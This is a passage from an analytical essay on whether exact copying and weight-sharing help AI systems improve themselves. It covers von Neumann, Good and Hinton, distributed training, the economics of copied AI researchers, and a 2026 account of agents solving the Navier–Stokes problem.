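He therefore designed a second method, called multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and for 0 if at most 7% do, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra components push the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a signal, much as a digital circuit restores a voltage. With components that fail once in 200 operations, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time on bundles of 1,000 wires, but only two or three times in ten billion on bundles of 10,000.

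Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of about 14,000 wires and about 42,000 components in place of each original one, or roughly 105 million in total. Making the bundles 25% larger would make errors 1,600 times rarer. He considered the method impractical with the technology of 1952, but not necessarily for a brain with billions of tiny components.

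A machine can be built from unreliable parts, but it will cost more. A single reliable component can replace thousands of unreliable ones.

Both methods depend on failures being independent. Von Neumann assumed that every component fails at the same constant rate whatever has happened before, and he called this unrealistic. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, his colleague Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than real brains were likely to have.

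Voting also does little to correct what Turing called errors of conclusion. Three exact copies of a program with a bug will give the same wrong answer. Voting among several answers from a language model has a similar problem when the answers share a mistake.

### Good on neurons, storage and recall

Gács (1986) explained that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, and that such a system must actively maintain its stored information, which would otherwise decay. Good had made the related point in 1965 that the brain must rely partly on redundancy to work as well as it does, because neurons are not fully reliable and some die during a person's lifetime. He inferred that a machine with reliable components would have an advantage, and thought it "just possible" that such a machine could become ultraintelligent without working in parallel on the brain's scale.

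Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine to need parallel hardware. He guessed that computer components would run about a million times faster than neurons, but he estimated that the cortex has about five billion neurons, which can all work at once. If one pulse in the computer did as much as one in a neuron, a machine doing one thing at a time would still be 5,000 times too slow. It would also leave most of its components idle at any moment, which Good considered a great waste.

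Good believed that storage was already a solved problem. He estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, or about 340 a day for 80 years. At 100 characters each, they would fill a gigabyte. He wrote that a machine of his day could store that much without great difficulty, but would probably need parallel hardware to find the right statement easily.

Good's example was a machine that receives several words and has to recall the word most closely associated with all of them. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, too many for an ordinary computer of the time to store where it could access them immediately. It could instead keep a list of associated words for each word, but then it would have to compare long lists entry by entry. He thought the brain searches its memories all at once, like someone who asks a whole theatre whether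 there is a doctor in the house.

As evidence, he cited a theory of word frequencies in which the effort of recalling a word grows with the logarithm of its rank. On that theory, the 10,000th most common word takes twice as much effort to recall as the 100th, whereas a search through the words in order of frequency would take 100 times as much. However, this evidence is indirect, and a computer that does one thing at a time can also search quickly if it has a good index. It can find any word in an alphabetical list of 30,000 in about 15 steps by repeatedly halving the list. But this method requires a known spelling, and recalling something relevant to a new problem is harder.

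Good also separated memory from intelligence when he discussed chess. A computer might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, but he called that a "hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorized openings nearly useless.

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to benefit from a perfect record of its experiences, perhaps on photographic film. This record would give it an advantage over most people, "with the possible exception of millionaires", who could pay for one of their own.

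### What the explosion argument needs

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, not these advantages. His own design illustrates this. He proposed a network of artificial neurons joined by connections of varying strength. A connection would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger when it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of becoming one step weaker when it went unused for some time. The network would therefore learn partly at random and gradually forget what it didn't use. Good wanted the chances to be small because the connections would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

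Good thus expected an explosion to start with a machine whose thinking part was not deterministic and could not retain everything. The machine could also use an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system, but human engineers have those too. If Good was right that such a machine could design better ones, its network did not need to be exact.

Good's premise about cost is more doubtful. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could "fairly probably" make an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no evidence for this. If spending twice as much produced only a slightly better designer, the next improvement might be no easier than the last, however reliably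 the machine worked.

Turing came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1950, when he compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most minds, when given an idea, produce less than one further idea on average, while a few turn it into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same.

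In this comparison, a small difference can have a large effect. If each idea leads to 1.1 new ones on average, a single idea has about 117 descendants in the 50th round, but if it leads to only 0.9, the chain almost certainly dies out. A perfect memory would keep all the ideas available, but it would not make any of them lead to more new ones.

### What the history of computing shows

In the 1960s, Good wrote that computers were already ahead of people in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people were ahead in imagination. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, but nobody did.

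Exact repetition and storage are not sufficient for an intelligence explosion, even in the quantities that Turing thought adequate for conversation. In 1950 the Manchester computer stored about 165,000 bits, which might have been too little. Turing guessed that year that a machine would need no more than a billion bits to hold a convincing typed conversation with a person. Ordinary home computers could store that much (125 megabytes) by the late 1990s, and they did not start an intelligence explosion.

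Turing had identified a different bottleneck, the time needed to write programs by hand. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so 60 people would need 50 years to write a billion digits, even if they threw nothing away. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead. Today's neural networks are closer to that plan than to the programs of his time, since engineers write the learning algorithm and training produces most of the rest.

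Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people have still supplied most of the ideas, so faster computers have removed only part of the work. This was not a slow version of Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines that can do the designing too.

Exactness may still matter despite this history. Just as oxygen feeds a fire that it can't start by itself, exact repetition and storage could speed up an explosion that some other ability had made possible.

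Several of Good's guesses about the design of intelligent machines have held up better than his date.

| Good's guess in 1965 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| An ultraintelligent machine before 2001 | Nobody built one |
| A very large artificial neural network | The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks |
| Massively parallel hardware | AI chips carry out thousands of calculations at once |
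| Learning partly through reward and punishment | Developers use reinforcement learning as one stage of training |
| Great fluency in ordinary language | Language models have it |
| Tiny radio transmitters linking the artificial neurons | Chips use wires, and the neurons are usually numbers in software |

Good guessed correctly about parallel hardware, even though modern components are far more reliable than neurons. With reliable parts, engineers did not need von Neumann's thousandfold redundancy, but large neural networks require so many calculations that doing them one at a time would take far too long.

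## Hinton's argument that identical copies can pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that identical copies of a neural network can combine what they have learned by averaging their weights, and that this is much faster than conversing, which is how Turing expected machines to sharpen their wits. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton recalled reaching this view at the beginning of 2023, while trying to make neural networks run on analogue hardware. He concluded that networks on digital computers are a better form of computation than brains, "because they can share better".

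Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a lecture abstract, gives the whole argument in a paragraph. It has five premises.

1. Exactly the same model can run on different digital computers, so its knowledge survives the loss of any one of them.
2. A brain, or an analogue computer that learns to use the peculiarities of its own hardware, loses its knowledge when the hardware dies.
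3. Thousands of identical digital copies can study different data and share the results by averaging their weight changes.
4. An analogue computer can pass on its knowledge only by having another one imitate its outputs, which is slow.
5. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change to reduce an error, works better in large networks than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

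Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the Forward-Forward algorithm. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his central claim about mortal computation, that the learned weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

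Suppose a factory makes two analogue chips to the same design. A connection set to 5 behaves as if it were set to 4.8 on one chip and 5.3 on the other, and millions of other connections are off by different amounts. A network that learns on the first chip adjusts its settings until they work despite these flaws. On the second chip, the same settings would correct for flaws that aren't there, so the network wouldn't work properly.

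Digital chips avoid this problem because engineers make them conform to a fixed list of operations. Kleiner explains that software depends only on this list, so it runs on any chip that implements those operations, however the chip works inside. This requires precise fabrication and a lot of energy. Hinton had hoped to avoid both requirements by letting each chip learn to work around its own flaws.

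Brains have the same problem as the analogue chips, because no two brains have the same neurons and connections. Even if a surgeon could measure every synapse in a physicist's brain, another person's brain could not use the measurements to do physics.

### How two copies combine their changes

Averaging is easiest to follow in a network with a single weight. Suppose the network predicts the price of a taxi ride in euros by multiplying the distance in kilometres by its weight. After each ride, the learning algorithm calculates a change to the weight equal to 0.1 × the amount by which the prediction fell short × the distance. Two copies each start with a weight of 2.

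1. Copy A processes a ride of 1 km that cost €4. It predicted €2, which is €2 too low, so its proposed change is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = +0.2.
2. Copy B processes a ride of 2 km that cost €6. It predicted €4, also €2 too low, so its proposed change is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = +0.4.
3. The average of the two changes is +0.3.
4. Both copies add 0.3 and now have a weight of 2.3.

Each copy now predicts both rides better, although it processed only one. The copies are identical again, so they can repeat the procedure with new rides.

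Developers already train large models this way. They run many copies on different chips, give each copy different text, and average the resulting changes to their weights. Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take one course and end up knowing what all thousand courses taught.

A single copy that processed both rides before changing its weight would also have arrived at 2.3. Averaging therefore teaches the copies nothing that one copy couldn't learn from the same data, but it saves time. A training run that takes a thousand copies three months could take a single copy up to 250 years. The real figure would be lower, because a single copy can update its weight after every ride and so make more progress with the same data. In the example, it would reach 2.2 after the first ride and 2.52 after the second.

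Hinton sometimes describes the effect more strongly. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he told a conference in 2023 that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". But averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. If copy B were one of a thousand copies, and the other 999 proposed no change, its +0.4 would shrink to +0.0004. Larger steps would offset some of this, but they would also magnify every other change. A fact that only one copy has come across may barely change the weights until it turns up again.

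### Averaging less often, over longer distances

In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy for a few hundred steps before the groups average their changes. If the groups exchange changes once every 500 steps instead of after every step, they can be in different cities with fairly slow connections between them.

However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that the combined changes are of lower quality. The taxi example shows why. If each copy trains on its one ride until it makes no error, copy A's weight reaches 4 and copy B's reaches 3. Their average is 3.5, which counts both rides equally. A single copy trained on both rides would settle at 3.2, which minimizes the total squared error, because the longer ride has more influence.

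In practice, averaging less often can do little harm. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared several averaging schedules for training a small language model on two machines. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 34.1 when the machines averaged after every step, 35.4 when they averaged every 128 steps, and 36.4 every 512. With four machines, averaging every 128 steps did slightly better than averaging after every step.

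*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reviews further evidence that the approach is practical. Training continues when some machines temporarily drop out, and it still works when the machines hold quite different kinds of data. Follow-up work found that the method becomes more effective as models get larger, and that it beats ordinary training in some settings. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a version for models with more than 100 billion weights.

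Hinton's third premise holds even when the copies differ for hundreds of steps, as long as they keep returning to a common set of weights.

### A trillion bits against a hundred

In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, whereas copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their weights. Even at one bit per weight, the copies share ten billion times as much. His figure varies between sources. The abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* puts the advantage at "millions of times", while Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of another of his lectures, puts it at billions.

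The comparison counts the numbers that the copies send, not what they learn. Suppose one copy reads a million words and then changes all of its trillion weights. Hinton estimates that a word carries about 6 bits of information, so the text contains about 6 million bits. Anyone who had the text and the original weights could repeat the calculation and get the same changes, apart from small rounding differences. The changes therefore can't contain much more new information than the text's 6 million bits, which is about 170,000 times less than a trillion bits. Sending the text itself would take far less bandwidth than sending the changes.

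The experiment with two machines supports the same conclusion. When they averaged every 128 steps, standard DiLoCo exchanged 94 gigabytes and reached a perplexity of 35.4. A compressed version exchanged 6.7 gigabytes, 14 times less, and reached 35.5, so most of the extra traffic had contributed almost nothing. With four machines, compression did worsen the result, raising perplexity from 33.3 to 35.5.

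A hundred bits is also more than it sounds, because it is enough to pick out one possibility among 10³⁰. How much a listener gets from a sentence depends on what they already know. An experienced chess player who hears that a game began with the Sicilian Defence can reconstruct the opening moves and guess both sides' plans, while a beginner learns only a name. Two specialists can teach each other a great deal in an hour because they spent years acquiring the same background.

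But people still have to spend those years acquiring a background, whereas copies of a model start with the same one. Averaging also passes on skills that nobody can put into words, such as the baker's feel for dough. A copy that receives weight changes doesn't have to process the text they came from, whereas a student who receives a textbook still has to study it. The study time saved is a better measure of the machines' advantage than the number of bits.

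### Distillation, the route that resembles teaching

Two networks with different designs can't average their weights, but one can still learn from the other through distillation. The network that has the knowledge, called the teacher, processes many examples, and the learning algorithm adjusts the other network, the student, until it gives similar outputs for them. The student doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the two can have different sizes or run on different kinds of hardware. Hinton expected an old analogue computer to pass its knowledge to a new one this way.

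The student can learn more from each example than it would from the correct answer alone. Suppose the next word in a text is "BMW". Ordinary training pushes the network towards that word and away from all the others. In distillation, the student also gets the teacher's probability for every other word, around 32,000 numbers in Hinton's example. The teacher may give "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. From that difference, the student can learn that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot. The full set of probabilities can convey far more than a single choice among 32,000 words, which conveys at most 15 bits.

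Distillation is still slower than copying, because the student has to process the examples one batch after another. It also transfers only the knowledge that the examples reveal. If none of them involves Portuguese, the student may learn little of the teacher's Portuguese, while a copy of the weights would include all of it.

Human teaching is even slower. A teacher says one word at a time and can't give the student the probabilities of all the words the teacher might have said. Good teachers partly make up for this by explaining why a tempting answer is wrong, which conveys similar information. Hinton therefore ranks the methods correctly in his fourth premise, but his numbers exaggerate the differences between them.

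### When averaging fails

Averaging depends on each weight having the same role in every copy. Suppose two networks learn separately to recognize birds. In one, neuron 1 responds to beaks and neuron 2 to feathers, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both networks work, but if someone averages their weights, each neuron responds partly to beaks and partly to feathers, and the merged network may do worse than either original.

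*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes evidence that models that share part of their training can often be averaged with negligible loss, but models with different starting points first need their neurons matched up. Hinton likewise says that copies can average their changes because they started out identical.

Models trained from the same starting point don't always combine well. Developers often take one model and train separate versions of it for different purposes, such as programming and medicine. Averaging versions trained with different settings, a technique called a model soup, has improved accuracy. However, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some versions interfere with one another and make the result worse, so it can be better to include only selected versions.

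Versions of a model can merge badly if they have trained separately for too long. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Horoi and colleagues found this problem and traced it to difficult examples that the versions had memorized and that merging discarded. Pooling may therefore work best for general patterns that many copies have found, and worst for unusual details that only one has learned.

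Researchers are also trying to merge models that differ much more. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports that simple averaging can work surprisingly well within a certain range, even for models of different sizes. Outside that range, the models may be incompatible in ways that more complicated methods can't easily fix.

One company can frequently average the weights of its own copies, but two companies that trained their models separately can't simply combine them. If future models learn on the job for months, one as an accountant and another as a chemist, their weights may drift too far apart to merge well. The models could still share what they learned through distillation, or in ordinary language as people do.

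### What copies in use actually share

In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean article on whether AI copies really learn and share instantly, a critic argues that chatbots don't learn from each conversation and immediately pass the lesson on to all the others, because their weights normally stay fixed during use. Hinton's description can suggest that they do. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually using stored notes of earlier conversations.

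This is correct, and it limits Hinton's argument to training. A developer can still collect useful conversations, train a new version on them and install it everywhere. The copies then share lessons, but after weeks or months. Whether developers can shorten that delay depends more on continual learning than on copying.

The same critic asks what would happen if one copy's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it. The same conflict occurs in training on a single computer, where two pages of the same book can have opposite effects on a weight. Either way, the algorithm averages the changes. A large network can also use other weights to tell the two cases apart, for example by learning that taxis cost more at night.

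Another objection in the article is that copies on different machines don't calculate exactly alike, because of rounding and the order in which chips carry out operations. These small differences in the calculated changes do little harm when the machines average the changes and then all install the same result. Pooling requires that the model can be copied and that its calculations are repeatable enough to keep the copies close together, but they don't have to be deterministic.

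### The case for mortal machines

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, think that giving up exact copies would be worthwhile. They admit that people could no longer move programs between machines, but they expect large savings in energy and manufacturing. In an ordinary computer, moving data between memory and processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. A brain avoids most of that traffic because it stores its memories in the same synapses that do the computing. Ororbia and Friston want machines to work similarly, and they argue that human-like AI may require it.

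The energy argument is strong for a single machine but weaker for a large number of them. Ororbia and Friston cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training GPT-3 therefore took as much energy as about 370 brains use in that time. But its developers had to train it only once, while every additional human expert needs a new brain and another 20 years. Counting training alone, more than about 370 copies of GPT-3 take less energy than the same number of brains. The full comparison also depends on the energy needed to run each copy, which low-power hardware would do most to reduce.

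Engineers may also be able to keep much of the energy saving without giving up identical copies. A chip that does arithmetic inside its memory avoids the energy-intensive step of moving weights to a separate processor, and it can still store those weights as exact digital values.

Even analogue weights might not be mortal, because a manufacturer could build in circuits to read them out, or distil the network once into a digital one and copy that. Kleiner distinguishes two interpretations of Hinton's idea. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details outsiders don't know, so better measurements would make it copyable. On the second, it depends on physical properties that no standard computer program has, and copying it might be impossible in principle. The analogue chips that engineers are likely to build seem closer to the first, so whether they could be copied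 in practice would depend on the cost.

Machines that can't share weights exactly can still learn well if they get enough data. *Learning in the Machine* (Ott, Linstead and colleagues, 2019) studied this inside a single network. Image-recognition networks usually apply the same weights at every position in a picture, which is hard to do in physical hardware because identical connections are difficult to make and maintain. The researchers gave each position its own weights and shifted the training pictures so that similar patterns appeared at every position. On handwritten digits, these networks reached 99.2% accuracy, against 99.3% for the usual kind. The separate weights also grew more alike, although nobody copied them. People who grow up in the same world perhaps come to agree on many things for a similar reason, but each has to gather the experience separately.

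### What pooling adds to an intelligence explosion

Hinton's argument shows that digital networks can gather knowledge much faster than people can, because thousands of copies can divide up the studying. His inference from faster learning to greater intelligence needs more support. He says pooling is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Yet that knowledge did not make GPT-4 a better designer of AI than the researchers who built it, and it could not take over their work.

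Pooling does not create a feedback loop by itself. When copies average their weight changes, they get better at what they can learn from the training data, but the learning algorithm and the network's design stay the same. If the copies have already studied all the available text, another thousand copies will find little new in it. An intelligence explosion requires AI that also improves the algorithm or the design.

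Such AI probably wouldn't have to pool its weights. Automated researchers could share their discoveries in written reports, as human researchers do, and each new system could train on those reports. They could also use copies as additional workers without merging anything. So pooling isn't necessary for an explosion. It isn't sufficient either, since it has long been used in training without causing one.

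Pooling could still make an intelligence explosion faster. Some AI systems generate their own training data, for instance by attempting mathematical proofs and keeping those that pass a computer check. If a thousand copies attempt different proofs, the methods that succeed can help train all of them. This shortens the generation time (the time an AI system needs to produce its improved successor) when practice is the slow part. It helps much less when the slow part is a single long experiment. If a new chip takes a year to manufacture and test, a thousand copies will still wait a year for the result.

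## Copying AI researchers

Copies of an AI system can help one another without averaging their weights, by working side by side as human researchers do. Once a system can do an AI researcher's job, its owner can copy it to staff a whole research department the same day. How much the department achieves will depend on how well research can be divided among workers who all think alike.

### What a second researcher costs

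*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares raising a person with copying a digital mind as ways to add a worker. In the United States, raising a child cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and people typically need two or three decades before they can do productive work. Copying a digital mind takes very little time, and the only cost is access to the hardware that runs it.

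Sotala draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 1994 and 2008 about "uploads", human minds moved into software. Hanson reasoned that employers would copy whichever mind accepted the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that type. They would keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than the cost of its hardware, so wages would fall to roughly that cost. If the same happened in AI research, the number of researchers would depend on the supply of chips instead of the supply of graduates.

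Training the first AI researcher may be very expensive, but that cost is spread across all its copies. If a company spent $1 billion on training and ran 10,000 copies, training would cost $100,000 per copy, less than half of Sotala's figure for raising a child.

An owner could also save a copy of an upload while it was rested and return to that copy whenever the working one got tired, an idea that Sotala credits to Carl Shulman. Language models already work somewhat like this, since each new conversation starts from the same weights. But going back to a saved copy erases whatever the worker has learned since, which matters much more for a year-long project than for a job that takes an afternoon.

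Digital minds might also copy single skills. In an extreme case that Sotala takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a whole population relies on a few shared modules, and each mind learns only a little. Copying a skill requires separating it from the rest of the mind. This is hard in a neural network because the same weights often serve many purposes, but copying the whole network doesn't require it.

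Copies also make good experimental subjects. Someone comparing two ways of teaching physics has to try them on different students, who may differ in talent. A researcher can make thousands of copies of an AI system, change each one slightly, test them all and delete the ones that got worse. The copies were identical beforehand, so any consistent difference between them must come from the changes.

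In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) lists the ability to make copies among the advantages that might let AI improve itself. He also points out that a system with more memory or faster processors performs better without becoming any better at improving itself. Extra copies are like extra memory in this respect, since running ten thousand copies of an AI researcher adds researchers without making any of them better at research.

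*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that the feedback loop requires this workforce to build AI systems that expand the workforce further. In a software intelligence explosion, the company can't buy more chips, so it has to get more work from the ones it has. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore models the number of copies as proportional to the available computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed per copy, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A discovery about learning doesn't double the number of human researchers in this way.

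### Training once and running many copies

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that copying gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the hardware more than doubles the output. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. Companies can therefore afford to spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

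Write T for the computing power that goes into training and I for the computing power that goes into running the copies.

1. With the same model, doubling I runs twice as many copies and doubles the output, so output is proportional to I.
2. Developers can exchange one kind of computing power for the other. If they train with ten times as much, they can get the same output with 10ᶜ times less for running the copies. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.
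3. Together these imply that output is proportional to I × Tᶜ.

If c is 1, a company that doubles its chips quadruples its output, because it can run twice as many copies and each copy gets twice as much done with the same computing power.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this can't go on forever. The trade-off between training and running usually holds over a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task. The first step also assumes that copies never duplicate one another's work. That is reasonable for answering customers' emails, because each problem is separate, but less so for research, where two workers who make the same discovery have achieved no more than one. If research output grew only as the square root of the copies' combined work, quadrupling that work would only double the output, and returns would no longer increase.

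### The duplication penalty

The duplication penalty, λ (lambda), measures how badly researchers get in one another's way. If N researchers work in parallel, their output is proportional to N to the power λ, where λ is at most 1.

| λ | Output of 10,000 copies, compared with one | Gain from doubling the number of copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 68% |
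| 0.5 | 100 times | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10 times | 19% |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes the loss to duplication and coordination problems. Copies may coordinate better than people. Sotala notes that people often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words, which should happen less between copies. But workers who think alike are more likely to duplicate work by having the same idea at the same time. So the λ of a department of copies could be higher or lower than that of a human department.

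Some steps also have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, says that if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. If 95% of a research project can run in parallel, a hundred copies finish it 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 copies only 20 times as fast. These speedups correspond to a λ of about 0.61 for a hundred copies and 0.33 for 10,000. A single value of λ may therefore be misleading, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do not assume that it stays constant. But a department with 10,000 copies can keep more of them busy by taking on more projects at once.

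There is little evidence about the actual value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, adjusting an earlier estimate that assumed 1. The two estimates also use different values of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The earlier one uses 3.1 and the revised one 2.4. In this kind of model, technology improves in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, so the earlier pair of values implies technological progress of 1.39% a year and the revised pair 1.34%. It would be very hard to distinguish between the two pairs using the historical record.

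Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the general point that such data can't identify λ separately from the other parameters. When research effort grows steadily, crowding and harder ideas have much the same effect. Their effects differ when the number of researchers jumps. If a company went from one AI researcher to 10,000 overnight, a jump without precedent in human research, ideas would be no harder to find than the day before, but the company's output would rise 10,000-fold with a λ of 1 and 1,000-fold with a λ of 0.75.

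AI companies could measure λ for copies much more directly by giving the same set of problems to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and recording how long each group took. This wouldn't settle whether any number of weak copies can replace one outstanding researcher, which Tadepalli doubts.

### When 10,000 opinions count as three

A research department also has to decide which projects are worth doing. Suppose each copy estimates how much a new training method would help, and the company averages the estimates. As with human estimates, averaging removes most of the random error but not the shared error, which here includes any error that comes from the copies' identical weights.

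Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of two copies. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

1. If each estimate has an error variance of V, the average of N estimates has a variance of V(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.
2. The average of M independent estimates has a variance of V/M.
3. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the copies are worth:

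M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Copies | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 10 | 99 |

If the copies' errors have correlation ρ, a vote among them is worth at most 1/ρ independent opinions, no matter how many copies vote. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 copies to 10,000 adds almost nothing, while cutting the correlation to 0.1 triples the value of the vote. The correlation will differ from question to question. It should be low for slips, such as a misread digit, and close to 1 when the weights encode a false belief.

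Copying also makes checking less effective. If three reviewers are copies and always miss the same bugs, they catch no more than one would. Hinton describes how identical weights let copies pool what they learn, but those weights also give them the same misconceptions, whereas no two people have exactly the same blind spots.

However, the formula applies to opinions, not labour. Ten thousand copies that amount to only three opinions can still run 10,000 different experiments, and the results will contain information that none of the copies had beforehand. Shared errors therefore do the most damage to decisions the department has to make without a test, such as which line of research to pursue for the next year.

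### Making copies differ

If AI researchers were deterministic, 10,000 copies given the same instructions would do the same work 10,000 times, so their λ would be zero. Exact repetition, though useful in a calculator, would be a handicap, so an AI department needs some way of making its copies behave differently.

The easiest way to get copies of an AI researcher to try different approaches is to let each copy choose its words partly at random, as most services already do. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of trying the approach that solves a certain problem. If 10,000 copies each make one attempt, at least one will almost certainly try it. But if the weights make that approach so unlikely that each copy has only a one in a billion chance of trying it, the chance that any of the 10,000 will try it is only about one in 100,000.

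Different instructions can change these odds. A manager might tell one group of copies to look for a proof, tell another to look for a counterexample, and forbid a third to use the standard method. An instruction that raises the chance of the right approach from one in a billion to one in a thousand helps as much as running a million times more copies. Different roles have a similar effect, since a copy told to find mistakes will read a passage differently from the copy that wrote it. But a new role doesn't add knowledge, so if the weights encode a false belief, the critic probably holds it too. Another developer's model may not, although it could share many errors if it learned from much of the same text.

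Variety also helps only if somebody can recognize the successes. A program can pick a correct mathematical proof out of 10,000 attempts if an agent has written it in a language the program can check, but nobody can be sure which of 10,000 business plans is best.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best-known example of many copies working together is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published on September 8, 2026. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, under a smooth outside force.

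According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff began work on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They started groups of agents on all the open prize problems, using a new internal model. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, the staff told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

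The staff had also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that succeeded had received some of these ideas and had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

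During the work, OpenAI finished training a better version of the model and switched the agents to it. The director of a human department would have to retrain every mathematician separately to get a similar improvement.

All the work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes) and 2.7 million messages. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message. The agents apparently spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on talking to each other.

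Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time employment, at roughly $7 an hour. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a mathematician's, but no employer could assemble 10,000 expert mathematicians within a week at any price.

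OpenAI has not explained how the 10,000 agents divided the proof among themselves or how often they repeated one another's work, so we can't work out λ from its account. How much the extra agents helped depends heavily on λ. If λ is 1, 100 agents would have needed a year to do what 10,000 did in 88 hours. If it is 0.5, they would have needed 37 days, and if it is 0.25, only 12 days. We can't estimate λ by comparing the run with the Euler result either, because the problems differed in difficulty and the Navier–Stokes agents started from the Euler solution.

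OpenAI's solution also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine. They built a flow with infinite speeds by combining an endless sequence of smooth layers, but the combined outside force was not smooth enough for the result to count as a solution. The mathematician Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this prize problem to be solved next. The agents might have needed far longer on a problem for which nobody had already developed a promising method.

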